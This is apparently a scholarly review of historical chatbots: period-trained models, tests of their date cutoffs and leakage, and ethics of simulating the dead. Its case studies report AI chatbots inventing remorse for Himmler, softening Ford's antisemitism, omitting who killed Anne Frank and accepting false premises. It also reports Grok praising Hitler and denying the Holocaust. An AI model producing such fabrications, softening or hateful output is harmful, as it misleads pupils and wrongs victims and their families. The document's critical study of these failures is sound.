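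Some limits affect how far these results apply to museum chatbots. Two-thirds of the questions date from 1881 or later, and all are in English. The judges are Claude models, so the team did not score any models from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each question calls for one short answer, whereas a visitor may talk to a simulation for half an hour. The team also avoided famous authors, so the benchmark does not directly measure how faithfully a chatbot would simulate someone like Darwin.

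### Pastiche

Underwood and colleagues found that passages from recent models exaggerate whatever makes old prose look different from today's. In the models' versions of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where the setting does not call for it, and women become excessively pious. The team calls this a "Wardour Street" coloration, after a London street once known for imitation antiques.

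The models also leave out the dull details that fill real documents. In an informal test, the team asked Claude Opus 5 to tell real sentences in an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s from machine-written imitations. It identified an imitation about the sleeves of a walking-dress partly because the sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". A real description of a summer dress listed pique, linen braid, pearl buttons, nainsook and Valenciennes lace, with no closing praise. Fashion writers included such details because readers needed to know what to ask for in a shop.

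This kind of error is hard for the public to notice, and museum visitors may find the exaggerated version more convincing than the real one.

Models are better at detecting the fault than at avoiding it. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) their own failed answers beside the real ones, the models picked the real one between 71% and 84% of the time. A chatbot in use has no real answer to compare with its draft, so this result may overstate how well it could correct itself. Still, the researchers suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect more on their own writing. Citing Gadamer, they doubt that keeping a model ignorant of later history is the surest way to build one.

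### Models whose reading stops in 1913 or 1930

Period models are meant to lack knowledge of later events, on the idea that a model can't reveal what was not in its training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford report in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that they trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest date in the collection, so Talkie does not represent that year in particular. The model is also poor at matching a particular date within the period its texts cover. In the Chronologic test, its chat version sounded on average 12.6 years later than the date it was supposed to match, perhaps because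 more of the surviving books come from later decades.

Transcription errors also damage the training text. In tests by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on the output of conventional software for transcribing scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Training such a model to hold conversations reintroduces modern influences. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it towards the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher, and finished with synthetic conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this process shapes the model's behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after it. When Yakura and colleagues had 240 people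 interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, the Talkie group was therefore using a model that a 2026 model had helped train. TypewriterLM, with its cutoff of 1913, avoids some of this because Luo and colleagues restricted its training replies to historical vocabulary.

Talkie scores poorly when it writes freely, but it leads on a different test in Chronologic, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the real answer than to any distractor. Talkie's base version, before conversational training, chose correctly on 39.5% of the missing-text questions and 24.9% of the new passages. Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 72 billion parameters, scored 10.8% and 8.8%, sometimes worse than guessing, because it assigned higher probabilities to distractors in modern prose. The fairest comparison is a model with the same design as Talkie but trained on the modern web, which scored 18.2%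 and 13.6%. Training on old text therefore does make Talkie better at recognizing what people wrote at the time, though it still picks the wrong answer more often than not.

The two tests suit different purposes. A historian of manners who wants to measure how the probability of a piece of advice changed between 1850 and 1910 needs well-calibrated probabilities. A museum chatbot only has to give one plausible reply at a time, and commercial models are much better at that.

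### Testing a cutoff with bits per byte

Makers of period models test a cutoff by measuring how much events on either side of it surprise the model. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia. They gave the models a short description of each with its year, and calculated

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a description is the sum of −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total into bits, and each extra bit means the model assigned the text half the probability. Dividing by the length in bytes, which for plain English is about the number of characters, allows a fair comparison between long and short descriptions.

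The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later ones. Over 100 characters, that gap adds up to 36.9 bits, which makes a typical later description roughly 130 billion times less probable than a typical earlier one. For the base version of Talkie, the average rises from 1.138 to 1.605. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that events became harder to predict after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the difficulty levelled off.

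These ratios are weak evidence by themselves. Talkie's later average is 1.41 times its earlier one, and the figure for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, is 1.42, though only 38 events in the collection fall after Llama's cutoff. The timing of the rise is more useful evidence, because each period model's surprise starts to climb near its own cutoff, while Llama's stays flat around 1913 and 1930.

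*Lüshi-1840* shows how such a cutoff can go wrong. Collections of classical Chinese seldom include dates, so the first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. That placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Most of the corpus predated 1644, and some of it was from the twentieth century. After repairs, the model's surprise relative to a modern model was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern models, this ratio was about 1.00. But the rise began in the 1820s, because the court chronicles that made up much of the later material end in 1820. The test detects where the sources end, which may not be the year in a model's name.

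### What leaks through

The same collection of events can be used to test for leaks directly. Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it knew of an event, what it was and when it happened. Their strict standard required the correct year and some correct detail beyond the question. By that standard, Talkie's chat version recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2%. They recalled 0.0% and 0.1% of later events, and less than 1% even under a looser standard.

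These low leakage rates are only partly reassuring, because a model that can't recall famous events of its own time would probably not recall a leaked later one either. It would also be a poor guide to 1913, since a person living then could recall far more recent history than TypewriterLM can.

Some leaks came from library catalogues, which may date a journal by the year it was founded and so let later volumes pass the filter. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaked names and dates are easy to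 recognise, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social values, which are much harder to detect, could also leak in.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Most historical chatbots are modern models instructed to disregard everything after a certain date, rather than period models. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Some of the questions were directly about something that had changed, such as who was president in a given year. Others were about words that had since acquired a new meaning, so a model with a cutoff of 2010 should not define "TikTok" as a video platform. A third group was about events that a later development had affected. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

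The instruction changed the answer in about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70.0% of those about words, but only 19.2% of those about indirect effects. It doesn't remove anything from the model's parameters. The model can avoid a fact that the question mentions, but without that cue, the fact still shapes the answer. The simulated Darwin that denies all knowledge of DNA has the same weakness.

Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Better prompts help too. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff and then recall one or two relevant facts from before it. On a selection of the indirect questions, this raised the share that GPT-4o answered correctly from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to "think step by step" lowered the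 share to 25.1%, possibly because spelling out the reasoning brought later events into it. (The starting figure is higher than in the earlier study because Asai and colleagues chose and marked the questions differently.)

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with its cutoff set to the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. They included only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff, so that every question tested whether it could suppress that knowledge. The plain instruction worked 72% of the time and the best prompt 89.5%.

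Newer models are probably better at this. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 overall on Chronologic's knowledge category, which includes 62 questions that call for ignorance. But most of those 62 questions name the later invention or fact, as the ferrite antenna question does. Neither study tested current models on indirect effects, where older models failed most.

Further training on period text doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained from scratch on old text followed the boundaries between periods more closely than modern models given further training.

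### A simulated Joseph Lister

Studies of named people are smaller and less strict than these benchmarks. *Speaking with the Past* (DaCosta, 2025) describes a chatbot of Joseph Lister, the British surgeon who pioneered antiseptic surgery and died in 1912. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from Lister's collected works, a letter to Louis Pasteur, a biography and two historical studies. DaCosta asked it 14 questions, ranging from Lister's date of birth to his views on later drugs, and repeated them in five sessions over a week.

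The chatbot gave accurate facts and kept up a formal Victorian voice. When DaCosta asked about penicillin, it claimed not to know of it. In one session it called antibiotics "a class of substances not known within my earthly experience", which suggests that Lister was speaking from beyond the grave. DaCosta also noted lapses, such as references to "those minute organisms now known as microbes" and to what "informed consent" might mean "in your time". The phrase about microbes may not be an error, because the word entered English around 1880. An elderly Lister could have said it, though a Lister of 1867 could not. DaCosta's sources cover his whole life, and the chatbot had no fixed year to speak from.

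DaCosta concluded that the chatbot was strongly faithful to Lister's voice. But DaCosta alone designed the chatbot, wrote its instructions, chose the questions and marked the answers, without comparing them blind with real passages. The instructions also told it to reflect Lister's "Quaker upbringing, scientific discipline, and lifelong commitment to medical advancement". DaCosta admits that this may have romanticised him and hidden contradictions in his writings.

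Chronologic gives another reason for caution, since GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, scored only 19.6 there for date style and 26.0 for new passages. Lister's own texts and DaCosta's detailed instructions may well have improved the chatbot's performance, but a modern reader's sense that its prose sounds Victorian is weak evidence of accuracy, because a caricature gives the same impression. The chatbot's sign-off, "I remain your humble servant in the cause of science", may be closer to mock-archaic English than to Lister's own writing.

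### Texts, minds and missing people

A model that scored 90 on every part of Chronologic would write passages that fitted their period as well as real ones do. Would it also represent how people thought? Underwood and colleagues note that some behavioural scientists hope historical models will reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings they were trained on. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen imagines talking to "the collective consciousness of an era".

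Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models represent the structure of the texts that happen to survive. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, claims about discourse and claims about whole populations. A model might support the claim that medical books of the 1880s preferred "real cause" to "primary driver". With more care, it might support a claim about how engineers argued over rifled guns in 1861. A claim about what Americans of 1861 believed about a subject would need evidence about people who did not write about it, and a model trained on texts contains none.

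Even the writing that survives is a narrow selection. About 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, with a bias towards American publications. Each book needed a literate author who could find a publisher, and a library that kept it. Luo and colleagues then discarded books that had scanned badly. DaCosta asked ChatGPT to look for bias in the Lister sources, and it reported a focus on white men and on elite British and European contributions to medicine. Broadstreet's blog post *History LLMs* describes such models as condensations of "historically contingent archives" that risk reproducing colonial hierarchies.

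The question about Macaulay shows how this could happen. If a library holds many colonial reports and few books by Indian nationalists, a model trained on its collection will tend to give the colonial answer when the user doesn't specify a point of view. Both answers come from real documents, so neither would fail a check for anachronism.

Chronologic has the same limitation, because its correct answers come mainly from published writing. Underwood and colleagues say that a model presented as representing people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very difficult to construct. Many of those people left no writing that could be used as correct answers.

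## Misrepresentation: what simulated voices soften, invent and leave out

A simulation can match the vocabulary of a period, get every date right and still misrepresent the person it speaks as. Critics of historical chatbots complain mostly of invention, softening and omission, and one reply can do all three. Invention means attributing to someone a fact, feeling or opinion that the record does not support, so rewording a documented view does not count. Softening means making something in the record milder, such as a hatred, a crime or a forceful way of speaking. Omission means leaving out something that a fair answer would include.

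Softening, invention and omission can wrong different people. Inventing an opinion misinforms the audience and, if the dead can be wronged, wrongs the person who never held it. Softening a campaigner's anger can also wrong her descendants, or a wider community, who value that anger as part of what she left them. Making a murderer seem gentler favours him and wrongs his victims and their families. Omission harms the audience most, because a pupil may look up a strange claim but has no prompt to look up a fact the reply never mentioned.

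### Himmler's regret

In early January 2023, software engineer Sidhant Chadda launched Historical Figures Chat, an app that used GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. According to The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, the app's simulated Heinrich Himmler answered a question about his legacy with "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended," and added that he had come to regret the terrible acts that others committed in his name and under his command.

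The real Himmler, who headed the SS and directed the Holocaust, told SS generals in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. The app's Himmler expressed remorse that the real man never showed. The app also softened what he did. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) points out that the reply presents an active perpetrator as a negligent leader.

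Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania with a master's degree in history, tried the app's Henry Ford, expecting it to do well on the assembly line and badly on Ford's antisemitism. In one reply, the chatbot attributed Ford's reputation to "a few isolated incidents". In another, quoted in The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, it said Ford deeply regretted the anti-Jewish articles he had published. Ford did issue a public apology in 1927, but he was facing a libel suit at the time, and historians have doubted that he meant it. A good answer would have included all of this. Cooper told the Post that the app's ghosts seemed to have "hired the same PR consultants". Futurism reported that the app also portrayed Andrew Jackson and Jefferson Davis, both slaveholders, as friends of equality.

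The app's portrayals were inconsistent. NBC News' *AI bot that lets you chat with Jesus, Hitler* describes conversations in which the simulated Himmler denied responsibility instead of apologising, and Hitler called the killing of Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary". The app also accepted false premises. When Cooper asked its Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, the app described the game in detail.

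Two causes are fairly clear. When a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, the developer acknowledged the limitation. According to The Jerusalem Post, Chadda also told NBC that he deleted any output he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, and NBC's reporters got an error message when they asked the simulated Nazis for their general views on Jews. If the hateful answers disappear, users will see mostly apologies, denials and evasions. Himmler's apology contains nothing hateful, so deleting hateful output could not have removed it.

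Chadda defended the denials by saying that real people are not always honest and that a politician will give a political answer. He is right that a faithful simulation of a liar would sometimes lie, but a real denial has an audience and a purpose, and a historian who quotes one tells the reader that it is false. The app, which offered Hitler for 500 coins, supplied none of that context. Each conversation began with a warning that it might be inaccurate, but the app's description in Apple's store advertised the feeling of "really talking to these historical figures". The app was also presented as educational and suitable for anyone over nine, according to Popular Science's *'Historical' AI chatbots aren't just inaccurate*.

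### Anne Frank and the question of blame

In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tested an Anne Frank chatbot from SchoolAI, a Utah company that supplies chatbots to classrooms. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. It suggested remembering the importance of learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame", and asked how understanding history might help build a more tolerant world. Unlike Himmler's apology, this reply contains no false statement, but it leaves out who was responsible, which was the point of the question. Schönemann called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing", disrespectful to Frank and her family, and said it violated every premise of Holocaust education.

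SchoolAI responded on 19 January in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025). Staff explained that their instructions had told the character to keep replies short, stay in character and concentrate on a theme chosen for the lesson. They had found nothing in the instructions that would directly minimise historical events. They also published answers from before and after the change. In the old answer, Frank says that she died of illness in a concentration camp and proposes to focus on building a better future. In the new one, she gives the camp as Bergen-Belsen and the date as early 1945, and mentions the years in hiding. A bracketed note outside the character's voice attributes the Holocaust to the Nazi regime. Frank then says, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people."

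The new answer is much better, but the character still blames nobody. She says that her family "were discovered and deported" without naming who did it, and the Nazis appear only in the note. The real Frank wrote in her diary in October 1942 that the Gestapo was taking away her Jewish friends and that English radio reported gassing, so the character could have named the perpetrators while staying in character. The closing line draws on a famous diary passage about people being good at heart, which Frank wrote in July 1944, shortly before her arrest. Because the line follows an account of her death, it reads as her verdict on the camps, but she left no writing from the camps.

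Harder (2025), in *(A)I Can't See Her*, argues that the original answer reflects how developers train language models to put politeness and apolitical neutrality ahead of historical accuracy, rather than an oversight. SchoolAI blamed its own instructions. The two published answers partly support both explanations. Rewriting the instructions brought in the missing facts, so the instructions mattered. But the uplifting ending remained, which suggests that it came from something else, either the model's general manner or the popular image of Frank in its training data.

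SchoolAI also promised guidelines for figures connected with atrocities, drawn up with educators and historians, along with content warnings, pointers to reputable sources and an advisory board. History teachers had told the company that the characters were "mostly accurate" but that they wanted more detail and direct citations. Such guidelines work best for a fixed list of characters, but SchoolAI's *Talk to Your Hero* lets pupils choose whom to talk to, and nobody can review every possible choice in advance.

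### Harriet Tubman's voice

21Ninety reported that on 16 July 2023 the Washington Post published an "interview" by the writer Gillian Brockell with a simulation of Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery in Maryland and guided others to freedom. The simulation was part of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Sal Khan, the nonprofit's founder, reprints parts of the conversation and answers the critics in his book *Brave New Words* (2024).

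Brockell found the simulated Tubman's language stilted. Khan replies that the real Tubman may have spoken in ways that would look ungrammatical today, that imitating them could feel like parody, and that her biographers probably misquoted her anyway. Harder says the makers accepted a loss of rhetorical force to avoid the appearance of caricature. Both descriptions are fair. The makers faced a record that other people had already altered, and they chose smooth modern English, which nobody thinks she spoke. The choice also shows in what the chatbot says. When Brockell asked whether the Combahee River Raid of 1863 had scared her, the simulated Tubman replied that faith had helped her overcome "any fear I might have felt". People don't usually speak of their own fear as a possibility, and the phrase suits a writer who has no evidence either way.

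Brockell also asked the simulated Tubman whether she had said that she could have freed a thousand more slaves if only they had known they were slaves, a line Tubman probably never said. The simulation answered, "Yes, that quote is often attributed to me," and explained that many enslaved people did not grasp the extent of their oppression. Khan points out that people do attribute the quote to Tubman, so the reply was not an outright fabrication, but he concedes that it should have mentioned the lack of any historical record. His defence does not cover the explanation that followed, which gives Tubman reasons for a belief that she probably did not hold and that demeans the people she rescued.

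The simulated Tubman's answer about reparations came from a deliberate restriction. Early testers kept asking historical figures about modern debates, such as Thomas Jefferson's opinion of gay marriage, so Khan Academy limited each character to matters the original person could have known about. The simulated Tubman therefore replied that people had not widely discussed reparations in her lifetime. Brockell objected that Tubman lived for 48 years after slavery ended and that "40 acres and a mule" was proposed in her lifetime. The simulation agreed, and said that Tubman had supported giving land to formerly enslaved people. The rule was meant to prevent anachronism, but it led the model to treat a nineteenth-century idea as a modern one. None of the replies that Khan reprints mentions that Tubman spent decades asking the government to pay her for her own wartime service.

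Khan presents the simulated George Washington as a success. Asked about slavery, the character admits to owning slaves, says he "grappled with" this all his life, and mentions the provision in his will to free them. The will did include that provision, but the reply leaves out Ona Judge, who escaped from his household in 1796 and whom he tried to recover until he died. A pupil who relied on the reply would learn how Washington felt about slavery but not about the people he enslaved.

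Black Enterprise was among the critics, publishing *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence*, and Khan reports that some readers thought it disrespectful to simulate a revered figure at all. Their complaint suggests that many people outside Tubman's family have a stake in how she sounds. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan writes that the version launched in 2023 did not change learning as much as many had hoped, and that the tutor now works inside the practice problems. He does not mention the historical characters.

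### Sixty-four instructions for Hedy Lamarr

Most accounts of these faults come from people who tested a finished product, but Lina Harder, a researcher at the University of Bergen, found them in a simulation she built herself. In the summer of 2024 she made a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-born film star who also co-invented a radio technique called frequency hopping. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, in English and German, and was exhibited in Bergen for 25 days. The interface placed visitors in a Hollywood café in 1951, with a five-minute countdown to Lamarr's press conference. Harder scripted the greeting and the farewell, and the model generated everything in between.

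Harder steered the model with 64 instructions about Lamarr's life, inventions and remarks, and about the tone to use and the topics to avoid. The model was to give short replies, use no modern language and know nothing after 1951. Harder gave it no letters, interviews or patents to search, partly because she lacked the rights and partly to see how well a general-purpose model could represent someone with little outside help. Visitors liked the result, especially those who had not used a chatbot before.

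Harder found the Lamarr chatbot polished and vague. She banned words such as "delve" and "tapestry", but the model obeyed only some of her rules. It credited Lamarr's fame in the 1940s partly to *Ecstasy*, a 1933 film. Lamarr's parents were Jewish, and her first husband, Friedrich Mandl, was an arms manufacturer with ties to fascist leaders. One instruction was to mention that her parents had opposed the match because of his connections with Mussolini and Hitler. In conversation, the chatbot turned this into "a difficult marriage". It did not bring up antisemitism, Nazism or Lamarr's Jewish ancestry unless a visitor asked very precisely, and it answered a question about her heritage with a sentence about "culture and resilience".

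Harder also asked what Lamarr thought of people who simulate a voice without consent. Speaking as Lamarr, who had never agreed to be simulated, the chatbot called it a violation of personal rights and integrity. The real Lamarr disowned the autobiography that ghostwriters wrote for her in 1966, and in 1998 she sued the software company Corel for putting her picture on its packaging. She would probably have agreed with the chatbot, but its reply contained nothing specific to her.

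These faults have different causes. Harder's instructions contained the correct date for *Ecstasy*, so the model had the information but failed to use it. Most writing about Lamarr concerns her Hollywood years, so the training data may have biased the answer towards the 1940s. The speech about consent is what a general-purpose assistant would say to anyone who raised the topic.

The chatbot's silence about Nazism is more difficult to explain. The likely causes include the model's training and Harder's own design, since she asked for short replies and set the scene just before a press conference. The silence may also have been accurate. Lamarr did not talk publicly about her Jewish origins, and her children said she never told them either, so the Lamarr of 1951 might well have changed the subject. Her reticence would then have been revealing about a refugee in Hollywood. But the chatbot was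 also vague about her marriages and much else, so a visitor learns nothing about her from its vagueness. To separate these causes, Harder would have had to give the same 64 instructions to the same model before and after its developers trained it to be inoffensive, which she did not do.

### What safety tuning does to a character

After a model's first round of training, developers usually carry out safety tuning, rewarding polite and harmless replies and discouraging abusive ones. This makes chatbots fit for public use, but it also affects every character they play. A model trained not to express contempt for Jews is less likely to write a convincing antisemite of 1920. The same training promotes the helpful, encouraging manner of a customer service agent, which does not suit Virginia Woolf. On Hello History, another commercial app, Harder found that Woolf, Tubman and the gay liberation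 activist Marsha P. Johnson all spoke in the same generic voice.

Weaker safeguards do not by themselves make a model more accurate. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after changes that appeared to encourage it to reproduce toxic content, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Two months earlier it had engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. Nobody had asked Grok to simulate a historical Nazi, but its behaviour suggests that if makers simply relaxed a modern model's tuning, it might draw on the antisemitism of the present-day internet, which differs from that of the 1930s in its targets, vocabulary and jokes.

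Some softening is also reasonable. Teachers told SchoolAI that they wanted age-appropriate language, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that a simulation could adjust the amount of graphic detail for young children. Good teachers do the same when they talk to ten-year-olds about a massacre. But a teacher knows what she has left out and can supply it when a pupil asks, while pupils who use a tuned chatbot cannot tell which omissions are deliberate.

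### Survivors, the murdered and the murderers

Kozlovski and Makhortykh take up the case in which these faults matter most. They imagine a chatbot that speaks as a Holocaust survivor with a synthetic voice and face, rephrases the survivor's testimony and answers questions the survivor never heard. Existing systems of this kind only replay recorded answers. To judge the imagined one, they apply a test from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who hold that simulating a real person is permissible when five conditions are met:

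- the person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some minimal positive value;
- the people who deal with it know what it is;
- its makers have taken appropriate steps against harm;
- the situation does not call for the real person's presence.

On presence, they acknowledge the view that only a witness can testify, but reply that the debate is becoming theoretical as the last survivors die. This reply is weak because the survivors' books and recordings will remain. The choice is between those and a simulation, so the objection that a simulation is not testimony still applies. On value, they find the minimal standard too low for genocide and ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. One benefit could be to reduce an omission in the existing interactive interviews. Most survivors who recorded them were children or teenagers during the war, because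 older survivors had died by the time of recording. A chatbot could give more prominence to writers such as Primo Levi, whose accounts differ markedly from theirs.

Transparency seems easy to satisfy in a museum, where visitors know that the survivor is dead, but Kozlovski and Makhortykh extend the condition to individual sentences, so that a listener can tell what the survivor said from what the software added. They suggest that the chatbot should say "I" only when it draws on the testimony and should announce any departure from it. For example, a simulated survivor would say that she had not done forced labour herself before describing it. They accept that such interruptions make the conversation less immersive.

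Kozlovski and Makhortykh's main example of harm is Eva Kor, a twin on whom Josef Mengele's staff experimented at Auschwitz when she was a child. In 1995 she returned to the camp and forgave all Nazis "in my own name", a decision that many other survivors disputed. A chatbot that stressed her anger would misrepresent her, and so would one that talked only of forgiveness. A chatbot might also extend her forgiveness to the genocide in Rwanda, about which she may have felt differently. They worry that language models favour common views, so a position as unusual as Kor's would tend to disappear. Safety tuning could instead produce a model that steers every victim towards reconciliation, as SchoolAI's did with Anne Frank, which would give all of them something like Kor's view and hide how much her decision set her apart.

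Someone could generate testimony for a person murdered in the Holocaust from the accounts of survivors with similar experiences. Kozlovski and Makhortykh call the result a memory loop, because the new testimony could only repeat patterns from the old. It would also leave out what is distinctive about the dead, since a simulated victim built from survivors' words would describe the camps from the standpoint of someone who lived. Text generators have made up Holocaust eyewitnesses without being asked to, and deniers can use a single exposed fake to cast doubt on genuine accounts.

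Kozlovski and Makhortykh conclude that a simulated survivor could meet the conditions on presence, value and transparency, but that meeting those on consent and protection against harm would take substantial further work. They give no definitive answer on whether such simulations are permissible. They do not want museums to wait until every question is answered, because practice is hard to develop without prototypes. They would also rather have Holocaust educators make the first attempts than technology companies.

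There is no comfortable choice for how a simulated perpetrator should behave. A repentant Himmler would be false. An accurate one would compose fluent new arguments for murder for anyone who typed a question, including people who came looking for them. A Himmler who refuses to discuss Jews, as in Chadda's app, leaves out the crimes he is remembered for. Historians face a version of this problem when they quote Nazi speeches, but they choose the passage, keep it short and surround it with their own commentary. A chatbot that speaks about Himmler, rather than as him, can do the same. It can report what he said at Posen and who was murdered on his orders without inventing new words for him.

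### Imperfect tools, films and better models

Khan has answered objections of this kind more fully than most developers. He warns against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, arguing that millions of children will never read a dense biography of Tubman and that a simulation does not stop anyone who wants to. The argument is strong against critics who would offer pupils nothing else, but schools have other options. Anne Frank's diary is short, teenagers have read it for generations, and in it she is angry and funny. The argument also relies on the simulation getting pupils interested enough to go further, which Khan presents as a hope. His later admission about the first Khanmigo concerned tutoring in general, so it doesn't show that the historical chats failed, but it does show that engaging software can teach less than its makers expected.

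He also observes that films and plays take liberties. *Lincoln* includes imagined private conversations, *Hamilton* alters its characters' looks and speech, and an expert could probably find mistakes in the performance of an actor playing Washington at Colonial Williamsburg, a living-history museum in Virginia. Editors have softened the record too. Harder recalls that Otto Frank removed passages about sexuality and family conflict from early editions of his daughter's diary. Distortion is clearly not unique to AI, but scholars could compare Otto Frank's edition with the manuscript because every copy was the same. Everyone who watches *Lincoln* sees the same scenes, so a reviewer's correction helps them all. Chadda's Himmler apologised to one user and denied everything to another. Khan says that anyone can vet an AI simulation, but each person checks only their own conversation, and another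 pupil may get a different answer.

Khan expects the technology to improve, and its factual accuracy already has. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the strongest current models make few mistakes on tests of period knowledge. A better model given Harder's instructions would probably date *Ecstasy* correctly, avoid her list of banned words and reject the story of Fred Trump's game of beer pong. It might mention that Americans discussed compensation for slavery in the 1860s. With access to the sources, it could also flag famous quotations that have no basis. Many inventions, and omissions caused by gaps in knowledge, should become rarer wherever schools and museums pay for the better model.

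Softening comes largely from what developers have decided to reward. A more capable model will follow those decisions more closely, so it may soften more skillfully. Developers could instead let it portray hatred accurately in a history lesson, but they would have to decide when, for whom and with what commentary. A better model also cannot recover what Tubman sounded like, because the people who wrote down her words changed them.

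A chatbot speaking in one person's voice also has trouble showing that people disagree about that person. Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, told Popular Science that "there are histories" rather than one narrative, and objected that the chatbot did not show where its account came from. A biographer can set out two interpretations of Ford's apology and say which is more convincing, but a chatbot speaking as Ford has to present the apology as either sincere or insincere.

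## Consent and whether the dead can be wronged

Harriet Tubman, Anne Frank and Hedy Lamarr never agreed to let anyone simulate them. Better models and fuller instructions would not answer that complaint, because it concerns whether anyone should speak as them at all. But all three are dead, and it is not obvious that a dead person can have a complaint. Those who think so can argue as follows:

1. People have interests that go beyond what they experience.
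2. Events after a person's death can set those interests back.
3. Speaking in a dead person's voice can set them back.
4. So doing this without the person's consent is wrong, unless something outweighs it.

People have an interest in something, in this sense, when they have a stake in how it turns out, as parents do in their children's lives. The conclusion depends on the assumption that setting back someone's interests without their agreement is at least a reason against an act. Nearly everyone accepts this about the living, so the dispute is mostly about the first three lines.

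### Harm that nobody feels

The experience requirement is the view that an event can be good or bad for people only if it makes a difference to their experience. Anyone who accepts it will reject the first premise. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026), a survey of the debate, sets out the two best-known counterexamples to it. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, but are so polite to his face that he never suffers for it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Many people judge that the deceived man is unfortunate, and that a real life is better than one in the tank that feels exactly the same. If either judgement is right, the experience requirement is false.

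Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves, reject both judgements. The main rival theories allow for harm that is never felt. One of them holds that it is bad for people when their desires are not fulfilled, even if they never find out. Without restrictions, this theory counts too many desires. Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's own life has hardly gone better. He suggested counting only desires about one's own life, and a wish about who may speak in one's name easily qualifies.

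### The missing subject

Epicurus gave the classic reason for doubting the second premise. He was writing about death itself, but his reasoning also applies to events after death. While we exist, those events have not happened, and once they happen, we no longer exist. The philosopher Ernest Partridge wrote in 1981 that "nothing happens to the dead", a line Geoffrey Scarre quotes in *Speaking of the Dead*. Nagel's deceived man exists while his friends mock him, but Tubman no longer exists when a chatbot misquotes her. Someone could therefore accept that unfelt harm is possible and still deny that the dead can be harmed.

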